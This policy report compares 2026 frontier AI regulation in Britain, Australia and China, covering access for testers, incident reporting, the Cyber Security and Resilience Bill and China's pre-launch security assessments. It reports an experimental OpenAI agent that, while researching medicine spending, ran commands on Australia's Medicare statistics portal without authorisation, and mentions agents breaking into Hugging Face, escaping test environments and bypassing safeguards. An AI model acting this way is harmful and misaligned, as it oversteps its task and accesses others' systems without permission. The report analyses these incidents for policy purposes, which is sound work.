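The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it. It examines what the most advanced models can do, including whether they could help someone hack into a network or make a biological weapon. It also tests safeguards by trying to get models to do things their developers trained them to refuse. AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists on its staff.

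Testing before release is useful because the developer can still fix what the testers find. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

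The institute is small compared with the industry it examines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), put the institute's funding at £80 million a year and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion. That is at least £25,000 of AI spending for each pound the institute receives. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since much of the £2 trillion presumably pays for chips and buildings, which don't need testing for dangerous abilities. But a body of this size can't examine every important model thoroughly, even if every developer cooperates.

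### Access without a right to it

The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this. Developers can therefore choose which models to share and how long before release. As in the United States, they can also release a model after a bad test result.

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, developers agreed to testing before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee reported the next year that the institute had been unable to get access to some of their models. There was almost no penalty available other than publicity, and the MPs wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused.

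In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their reviews. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes this as a block on all testing bodies outside the United States. The institute regained access after 17 days. Narayan said ministers had worked to preserve access through talks with the companies and the US government, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

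Seventeen days is not long, but the episode showed that the institute depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies, a weakness in the British arrangement that the 2024 refusals had not revealed. A developer may be willing to let British scientists test its model and still comply if its own government asks it to wait.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private evaluators, for example by setting requirements for firms seeking certification from the national accreditation service. They also suggest research on how to verify claims about AI and trace what AI agents do. The private evaluators would be useful abroad too, because Illinois will need qualified auditors by 2028 and few firms seem likely to be ready. But neither proposal replaces early access, because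 someone still has to examine new models before release, and private evaluators have no more right to see them than the institute does.

### The bill that never came

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding. The government postponed the bill repeatedly in 2025, and by late 2026 the plan had lapsed.

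Disagreement inside the government seems to be part of the reason. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers wanted Britain to lead the world on AI regulation but were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but also appealed to developers' own judgement, telling them that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Britain has no frontier AI law to make that advice binding.

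### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, makes the most detailed case for a statute. The committee has 11 MPs from three parties, and seven of them, including the chair, Liam Byrne, are from the governing Labour Party. The report began with an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), published under the committee's earlier name, records the evidence that Narayan and two other ministers gave to that inquiry in July. The committee's recommendations don't bind the government, which by convention replies within about two months.

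The committee praises the institute's work but says that it "is not a regulator". In the committee's view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last gap may be the most serious, because early access is much less useful if the developer can release the model whatever the testers find.

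The report lists ten gaps in British law, shown in the first column below. The second column gives the kind of power that would fill each gap, and the third gives a law or bill from California, New York, Illinois or the US Congress that does something similar. The committee's own recommendations may differ from these.

| Gap | Power that would fill it | Similar provision elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
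| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | A legal definition of the risks that count | California's catastrophic risk (in force) |
| Access to models | A right for the institute to demand a model | Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act (draft) |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Compulsory audits | Illinois's yearly audit (from 2028) |
| Internal deployment, training and containment | Reports on internal use, and a power to restrict it | California's summaries (in force), FRONTIER Act orders (proposed) |
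| Safety evidence before release | A duty to submit evidence, or to wait for approval | MONITOR Act approval (proposed) |
| Incident reporting | A deadline for notifying an authority | New York's 72 hours (from 2027) |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency orders, with a right of appeal | FRONTIER Act orders (proposed) |
| Irreversible release | Checks before a developer publishes a model's weights | FRONTIER Act orders, if issued before release (proposed) |
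| Liability and redress | A right to compensation from the developer | SAFE AI Act liability (draft) |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from dismissal and other retaliation | Illinois's protections (from 2027) |

Several of these gaps need to be filled together. If a minister had the power to stop dangerous models, the statute or the courts would have to define "dangerous". The minister would also need access to the model, or a report of what it had done, to know when to use the power. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection, however, would be useful even if Parliament passed nothing else.

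The harder problem, which the committee acknowledges, is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Britain can still set conditions for selling in Britain, as New York does for companies based in California. Such conditions should work reasonably well for requiring incident reports and evidence before release, because the companies want to keep their British customers.

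Regulating companies through their sales in Britain works less well for internal deployment. A British rule about products on sale would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Parliament could require any company that sells in Britain to describe how it uses its models internally, but a British inspector would have difficulty checking the answer in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is a partial exception. It belongs to an American company but has its headquarters in London, so British law could apply to at least the work it does there.

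Open-weight models are the most difficult case. The committee is particularly worried about Chinese ones, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. A Chinese laboratory that publishes a model's weights may have no office or revenue in Britain and may not know who there has downloaded them. A power to stop such a model would therefore apply to British companies that host or use it. This could keep the model out of banks and hospitals, but it would do little to stop criminals from using it. If China joined, an international agreement on what to check before publishing weights would deal with the problem more directly.

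In early September 2026, peers in the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, including a "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government might order a company to stop serving a model to British users, or order a data centre in Britain to stop running it, but it couldn't switch off a model running in Texas. Critics of the idea said British firms would still depend on foreign technology, which was the unsolved half of the problem in Kelly's headline.

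Incident reporting looks like the easiest gap to fill, but Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that a compulsory scheme would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident". She also argued that companies need to monitor their agents, because many agent incidents have come to light only months later. She is right that a 72-hour deadline that runs from discovery achieves little if companies aren't looking for incidents.

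Beyond the ten gaps, the committee describes five approaches to regulation that may all be necessary:

- targeted laws for known risks
- a general duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are violated
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- an international convention

A duty to prevent harm would go well beyond the disclosure laws of the American states. A company with a weak safety framework can easily comply with New York's law, but the same weakness could put it in breach of a duty to prevent harm. Developers would also find it much harder to predict what such a duty required, at least until a regulator or court had decided what counted as doing enough. The committee accepts that each approach has limits on its own and wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

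### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government chose a narrower route through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as healthcare, energy and drinking water from attack and disruption. On 12 October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-enabled attacks and against loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. He gave the reporting of near misses as an example. That would go further than South Korea's draft incident rules, which seem to apply only after someone has been harmed.

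A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment's stated aim was to find out how cyber security incidents involving AI occur and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Secondary legislation means detailed rules that ministers write under powers in an Act. Parliament can normally accept or reject these rules but not amend them. The same package would limit the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would exclude South Korea and Japan, which have their own AI safety institutes.

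Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving the government much wider powers than that aim suggests. In her account, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. It could also require developers to test their own models, and could sanction companies that didn't comply.

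The bill could reach a foreign developer. According to the UK government, regulators would be able to designate the most important suppliers to essential and digital services as "critical suppliers", which would then have to meet mandatory cyber security requirements. Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could be designated. She thinks the same could happen to the developer of an open-weight model that the company had built on.

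A water company might use an American model to help run its treatment plants. If the model failed or an attacker took it over, thousands of homes might lose clean water, so a regulator would have good reason to treat the developer as critical. The case for designation would be weak if the company used the same model only to draft letters to customers. The case depends on how much an essential service relies on the supplier, so a modest model could be covered because a hospital relies on it, while the most capable model in the world might not be if no essential service uses it.

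This route is badly suited to testing before release, because a developer is not yet supplying anyone with an unreleased model. If the developer is already a critical supplier because of an earlier model, the government could perhaps use its powers to ask about the new one. But a start-up about to release its first dangerous model would have no British customers, so it would not be a critical supplier.

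Enforcement would also be hard in the open-weight example. The energy company may have downloaded the model for free, without a contract or the developer's knowledge. A British regulator could designate a laboratory in Hangzhou, but it could hold the energy company responsible much more easily.

### A cyber trigger or a ministerial discretion

The trigger here seems to be a decision by ministers or regulators, which they can make for cyber security purposes. Neither Smith's account nor the government's describes a capability threshold, such as a set level of hacking ability.

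The government and Smith could both be right, because the government describes what the power is for and Smith describes how much ministers could do with it. If so, the clause is best read as giving ministers broad discretion within a limited field. It would not let a minister act against a model merely because it gave good advice on making a biological weapon, unless that also threatened the security of an essential service. Within cyber security, much would depend on rules that ministers had not yet written.

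Discretion has some advantages. AI abilities change faster than Parliament can pass laws, and a threshold set in 2026 could be useless by 2028. Discretion also avoids Governor Newsom's objection to compute thresholds, since ministers could act on a small but dangerous model. But a developer can't tell in advance whether the rules will apply to it, and a future minister could use the same power more aggressively or not at all.

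Smith's complaint about scrutiny is strong. The government tabled the clause at the last stage that allowed substantial amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Narayan had promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians and technical experts, but the amendment came only seven days later. The later consultation with industry will help with the details, but it won't address the objection that Parliament shouldn't have granted the power at all.

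The bill was close to the end of its passage by late November. *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Four days later, the article still described the legislation as proposed. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can receive Royal Assent and become law. The government has a majority in the Commons, so its own clauses are unlikely to fail there. Even after Royal Assent, developers would probably have few specific duties until ministers write the secondary legislation.

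The committee published its list of ten gaps only six days before that debate. At this stage MPs deal with changes made by the Lords, so they had very little scope to add new clauses based on the committee's findings. Acting on most of the findings would require a separate bill.

### Reynolds and the committee

Business Quarter reported that Metreweli told the Doha Forum on 5 December that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, like safety assessment in aviation and medicine, and her recommendations covered open-weight models. Such support was unusual from the head of an intelligence service. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected legislation to require such testing.

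Reynolds argued on BBC One that frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law could do little to restrain it. He accepted that increasingly capable models create security problems, but warned that if Britain alone passed a law to slow development, it might lose access to foreign models, including those it needs to deal with these problems.

Good evidence supports the last point. Narayan reports that officials in two government pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. If developers withheld their newest models from Britain, the people defending those systems would have worse tools than foreign attackers. Smith cites research finding that developers already delay or withhold some releases in Britain, even though the country has no frontier AI law.

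The weak part of the argument is its assumption that a testing requirement would slow development. Parliament could require developers to let the institute examine a model two weeks before its British release, without giving anyone the power to delay that release. This would take some of a developer's staff time and very little else. New York is imposing duties on frontier developers without any sign that they will leave, and Britain has more than three times as many people. Although a company can block British users more easily than it can cut one state out of the American market, a threat to withdraw seems much more credible against a licensing system than against a duty to share a model that most developers already share.

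The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, by contrast, thinks that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if people trust the technology. It thinks recent incidents have damaged that trust, because AI agents escaped from test environments, bypassed safeguards and accessed government systems. The committee also argues that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. At present, a company can make that decision for the whole country by releasing a model.

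People adopt plenty of technologies they distrust, so the argument from trust is less convincing than it sounds. The democratic argument is better because it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI, and Reynolds's warning about access doesn't rebut it. If he is right, though, Parliament may have less of a choice than the committee assumes. It could formally reject a risk, but the main result could be that British users lose access to the model while the danger from foreign users remains.

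The committee sees the 17-day interruption in access as proof that Britain can't rely on voluntary access, while Reynolds sees it as a reminder that a British statute doesn't bind the White House. If testing before release had been compulsory, the developers would have had to refuse either the American request or the British requirement. They would probably have postponed the British release until Washington was satisfied, and the institute would have got the models no sooner. A statute might still have given British ministers a stronger position in the talks, because the delay would have cost the companies money.

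On balance, Reynolds has a reasonable case against making developers wait for British approval, but a weak one against requiring incident reports, whistleblower protection and a basic right of access. Those duties would not delay any release, and companies will have to meet some of them in American states anyway.

The government prefers an international agreement. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to propose a Manchester Compact on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants the negotiations to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, but he has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish. The committee also wants an international convention and has asked for evidence on what Britain's role should be. The disagreement is mostly about whether Britain should legislate before the talks or wait for them.

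Metreweli's comparison with aviation supports Reynolds's preference for common standards over separate national ones. Britain doesn't test every American aircraft from scratch, because British and American regulators recognise much of each other's work. But this arrangement depends on both countries having a regulator with legal powers, and neither has one yet for frontier AI.

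## Australia: the six duties announced in November 2026

Australia's government has promised a statute on frontier AI, which Britain's has resisted. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six safety and security duties for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them. The government had not yet introduced a bill, and on 1 December the technology magazine Information Age still expected legislation in 2027. Less than a year before the announcement, the government had decided that Australia's existing laws were sufficient.

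### From guardrails to standards

In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They included testing, human oversight, record keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions made with AI. The proposal also covered advanced general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody could foresee all their uses. One option was a single AI Act for the whole economy.

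The National AI Plan of December 2025 abandoned the guardrails and relied instead on existing laws and regulators and a new AI Safety Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan, lists separate reviews of copyright, healthcare and the software in medical devices. In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence Government response* (2026) still said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. This approach works well enough for many uses of AI, since a medical regulator can recognise a dangerous diagnostic tool. But it left no regulator clearly responsible for a company training a powerful model in California.

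Albanese changed course in a speech at the University of Sydney in mid-July. He promised national AI standards in law, drafted by a new Office of AI in his own department, and warned against leaving Australia's security to "the control of foreign monopolies", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The best-known parts of the speech concerned the energy use of data centres and payment for Australian artists and writers. A week later ministers published a list of AI safety priorities. According to the legal scholar Henry Fraser (2026), the list included privacy, safety at work, surveillance pricing and automated decisions by government. His summary mentions no duties specific to frontier developers.

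By the time of the speech, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, but the government didn't know. The breach therefore can't have prompted the decision to legislate, though it is probably why frontier safety became such a prominent part of the plan.

### The Medicare breach

The agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, which OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)).

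The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on Australia's public health insurance. According to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent submitted commands through the public side of the portal, without an account or password, and the server ran them. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

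OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. Albanese also said no personal information was believed to be involved. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data was aggregated and has since been made public. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

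The delay in telling anyone caused more anger than the breach itself. Information Age reconstructed most of this timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which was the date in the United States at the time.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
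|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
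| By 24 September | Albanese describes the breach in a speech at the United Nations | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited about four weeks before writing to an address meant for tips from the public. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) notes that staff checked this inbox only once a day. The messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready.

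Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The company apologised and said it "should have handled our response better" (The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026)). It also promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)).

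A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 72 hours of recording the incident internally, as New York will require for incidents on its list, the government would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks sooner. The first 54 days would have passed anyway, because OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed what its agent had done, and the government itself was to blame for the last nine days.

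The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures had been built for malicious hackers and were not designed to recognise this new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so its policy implications were slow to reach the people who needed to consider them.

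### What the six duties would require

So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists the duties that the government announced on 10 November. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. notify the government rapidly of incidents
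4. allow independent evaluation of their models
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes

The first duty is the most relevant to the Medicare breach because it covers models still in development. "Security controls" could mean protecting a model from theft, preventing it from attacking others, or both. The OpenAI agent needed the second kind. If the law covers only theft of model weights, a company could comply fully without preventing an experimental agent from attacking a government website.

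The duty to manage serious risks could be the most demanding. The American state laws mostly require a company to describe its safeguards and then follow that description. A duty to manage risks would go further if a regulator could judge the safeguards themselves inadequate. If it only required a company to have a process for managing risks, it would add little to the framework in the fifth duty. The government hasn't said which it means.

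The government's examples of reportable incidents include "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with what the developer intended. This would cover the Medicare breach, which injured nobody and caused far less than the billion dollars of damage in New York's definition of catastrophic risk. It could also cover trivial cases, such as a model writing a rude poem when its developer wanted a polite one. If developers reported every such case, the regulator would soon stop reading the reports. The drafters could limit reports to unauthorised access, evasion of controls, and actions that affect someone outside the company. The government also hasn't specified how many hours "rapidly" means.

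The fourth duty requires companies to let outsiders examine their models, which goes beyond the Illinois audit. Evaluators would apparently get access to the models, which Britain's institute still has no right to demand. But the announcement leaves open who the evaluators would be, who would pay them, and whether they would see a model before its release. One candidate is Australia's own AI Safety Institute. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*, the institute's work includes joint tests with other countries and collaboration with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding. The rapid review asked the institute to consider how much evaluation capacity it would need, so it may not be ready for a large role.

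Publishing a framework should be the easiest duty to meet, since the largest developers already do it for California. The sixth duty would only require companies to follow later versions of the standards, which would probably let the government change the details without a new Act each time. That seems sensible for a technology that changes this quickly, but a company deciding whether to enter the Australian market can't know what those later versions will require.

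The list does not include whistleblower protection, approval before release, or an explicit power to stop a dangerous model. The EU, California and South Korea already have duties in force, so Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover" is hard to accept. Most of the six duties have a close equivalent in EU law.

### Which companies are "frontier"

In its documents, the government uses "frontier AI" to mean the most sophisticated models of the day, according to The New Indian Express. It has stated no other threshold, such as a compute or revenue figure or a test of what a model can do.

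The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify. A cheaper model a few months behind them is harder to classify, though it may be just as good at breaking into a portal. Whether a model fits the description also depends on its rivals, so the law could stop covering a model as they improve, as under South Korea's technology condition.

It is also unclear whether the duties would cover every model that a frontier company makes. The agent in the Medicare breach was an internal experiment and may not have been OpenAI's most capable model. If the law applied only to frontier models, OpenAI could argue that the agent fell outside it, but that argument would fail if the law covered all of a frontier company's models. The November announcement refers to companies, which suggests broader coverage, but its definition refers to models.

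The drafters have several options:

- **Copy California's figures.** The same compute and revenue thresholds would be easy for companies that already comply there.
- **Use the EU's 10^25 FLOP.** This would cover more developers, some of them well behind the frontier.
- **Test for dangerous abilities.** A threshold for hacking skill would best fit the Medicare breach.
- **Let the regulator designate companies.** The regulator would need criteria, and companies a way to appeal.

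Combining California's compute threshold with a power to designate seems best. Most companies would know in advance whether the duties applied to them, and the regulator could still act on a dangerous model trained with little compute.

Whatever the threshold, the duties would apply only to companies that want to operate in Australia. The agent broke into the portal over the internet, and it could have done so even if OpenAI had never sold anything in the country. A foreign developer with no plans to operate there could therefore cause the same breach without having to report it to the Australian government.

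### The regulator, the penalties and the timetable

Legislation will establish the regulator, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports. Some coverage, including So's article, less accurately describes it as already established. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* says the regulator would monitor compliance and work with the AI Safety Institute on technical oversight.

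It could impose "significant" penalties, but the government has given no amounts. A fine on the EU's scale would matter to a frontier developer, but one as low as South Korea's would have little effect.

Criminal penalties are a separate possibility. The government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations on the day it announced the duties, but several are only to consider a measure. One of these is to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and an offence of "failure to prevent" for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by their models.

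Such an offence would cover incidents like the Medicare breach, which may not have broken any existing Australian law. Hacking offences usually depend on a person's intent, and it seems that no one at OpenAI intended the breach. A failure-to-prevent offence depends instead on what precautions the company took, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that an employee intended the break-in or decide whether a model can intend anything. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. The difficulty would be deciding which precautions are reasonable when even developers can't reliably predict what their agents will do.

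In July, Albanese expected to introduce the AI standards bill in early 2027. The November announcement gave no date and promised more consultation first. A parliamentary committee on AI was due to report by 30 November.

The government plans to put the six duties in the same legislation as the renewable energy requirements for data centres and the copyright protections. This could delay the duties, because copyright is one of the most bitter disputes in Australian AI policy. Incident reporting has few open opponents, so if the negotiations drag on, the government could put the reporting duty in a short bill of its own.

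### Responses from industry and lawyers

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would work with the government on the legislation and was studying the review's recommendations. OpenAI was in a weak position to object, and the details that would cost it money are still undecided.

Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wants the country to "attract training compute" and regards its copyright licensing arrangements as the main barrier. The rapid review similarly recommends that Australia encourage frontier companies to do research, training and safety work there, to gain more influence over them.

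She has a point, because an Australian inspector can visit a data centre in Sydney much more easily than one in Texas, but "only" goes too far. A company can send an incident report from anywhere, and evaluators can often test a model remotely. The government is also trying to attract AI training while ruling out a copyright exception for text and data mining, and Arabia says the existing rule drives training away. A government that has worked hard to win a large data centre may also be reluctant to fine the company that uses it.

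The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* considers how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI system accesses data without permission, and lists OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face among recent incidents. In July, Fraser welcomed the renewed energy in AI governance but had reservations about the government's messaging on its priorities.

Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke defended the reporting duty, saying that when AI "goes rogue" the report should come immediately. He also wanted government and companies to remain free to use AI "to find vulnerabilities before others do". These two aims could conflict when the law is drafted. If a security team asks an agent to attack the team's own network, the agent's actions will look alarming in a log. The law will need to distinguish this from an agent that attacks a network when it was only asked to do something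 unrelated, such as look up a price.

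## China: registration and security assessment of AI services

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, and companies must meet the main ones before they launch a service. The rules apply to services that are available to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion, with no compute threshold. A simple public chatbot can therefore need a security assessment even though a far more capable model used only by its developer does not.

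### Public reach and influence on opinion

The central rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven national authorities issued together, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs most of the registration and security assessment process. Under Article 2, the measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China.

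The security assessment applies to a narrower group, services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Roughly, these are services that let people express views to a large audience or that could move many people to act. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that an earlier draft would have required an assessment from every provider of generative AI to the public. It also notes that a company counts as a provider if it offers its model through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model.

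The Measures don't say how many users or how much influence a service must have to be covered. A general chatbot that discusses the news is presumably covered, and a tool that helps a factory write maintenance notes probably isn't. Companies whose services fall between these examples have to ask regulators or guess whether they are covered.

In 2026 China finalised a newer, more precise regulation on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. It bans virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. According to a University of Cologne blog, providers need a security assessment when they launch, make major technical changes, or pass 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These criteria all concern the service and its audience,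 so providers have the same duties whether their companion is built on a weak model or a frontier model.

### The steps before launch

A company that wants to offer a covered chatbot has to:

1. test the service against a national standard and write an assessment report
2. file the service with the CAC through its local office, and submit the report
3. file the algorithm, a separate duty that comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

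A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office, without repeating the national filing.

The "filing" procedure works more like an approval than a notice, because the assessment has to come before the public launch. No American state has a comparable procedure for frontier models, and the MONITOR Act is still a bill in Congress.

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registrations for 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They completed 133 of those filings in September and October, including three for services that run on phones and one for an AI companion.

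After launch, the app must show the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to put both a visible label and a metadata label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes. These labels help people recognise a fake video but don't limit what a model can do. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of China's AI rules intensified in 2026, partly because of the labelling rules.

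### What the tests look for

The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, was published in April 2025. "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, so compliance is formally voluntary, but in practice companies can't ignore it. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) calls it a de facto benchmark for registering large models.

An earlier document from the same standards committee, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, shows what this kind of assessment involves. It concentrates on 29 types of risky content in four groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, and violations of other people's rights. The company must put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must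 refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses anything remotely sensitive.

A 90 per cent pass mark is tolerable for ordinary content moderation, where one bad answer usually does limited harm. It would be useless for weapons, where even one workable method for making a pathogen would be unacceptable, because a model could fail on 100 answers out of 1,000 and still pass.

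The same document tells providers to pay attention to the risk that models might deceive people, copy themselves, or be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass mark for any of these. The drafters therefore knew about these severe risks but chose, at least at that stage, to set tests for other things.

### What officials receive and what the public can see

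Officials receive the assessment report and details of the algorithm. Companies must also keep logs that the authorities can use, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

The public algorithm register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025, and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* found that nearly 88 per cent of the registrations concerned generative AI. The CAC also publishes the names of filed services every few months. The public can therefore check whether a chatbot has a filing number, but, as in South Korea, only the state receives the more useful documents, such as test results.

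This matters more because the company does the testing. If it wrote easy questions or graded the answers generously, outside researchers couldn't tell from the public lists. Officials might notice, but they handle filings for hundreds of services a year and probably can't examine each one closely.

### Severe risks in law and in guidance

China's leaders are plainly aware of the risks that frontier AI laws elsewhere address. The binding rules on AI services have barely caught up.

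| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of cyber misuse, weapons and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | In force since August 2023, binding | No specific duty |
| Labelling rules | In force since September 2025, binding | None |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Published April 2025, recommended but needed for filing | Main focus is on content |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force since January 2026, addressed to the state | General call for risk monitoring |
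| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Issued September 2026, not binding | Covers risks from agents; version 2.0 already covered malicious models and loss of control |
| Security standard for AI agents | In development, would be mandatory | Not settled |
| Export control catalogue | Draft, with registration already required | Would ban exports of some tools for generating malicious code |

The amended Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking of these documents to mention AI risk. Article 20, as quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation" for AI. Regulators can cite the article when they write new rules. Because it is addressed to the government, it doesn't require developers to test for anything, and companies can't violate it.

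The AI Safety Governance Framework is much more detailed but has less legal force. The standards committee published version 2.0 in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the framework sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. Because it considers intelligence, this grading is closer to a capability threshold than anything in the Interim Measures, but a high grade creates no legal duty. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts over 30 safety measures in the framework, such as the ability to restore an earlier version of a model.

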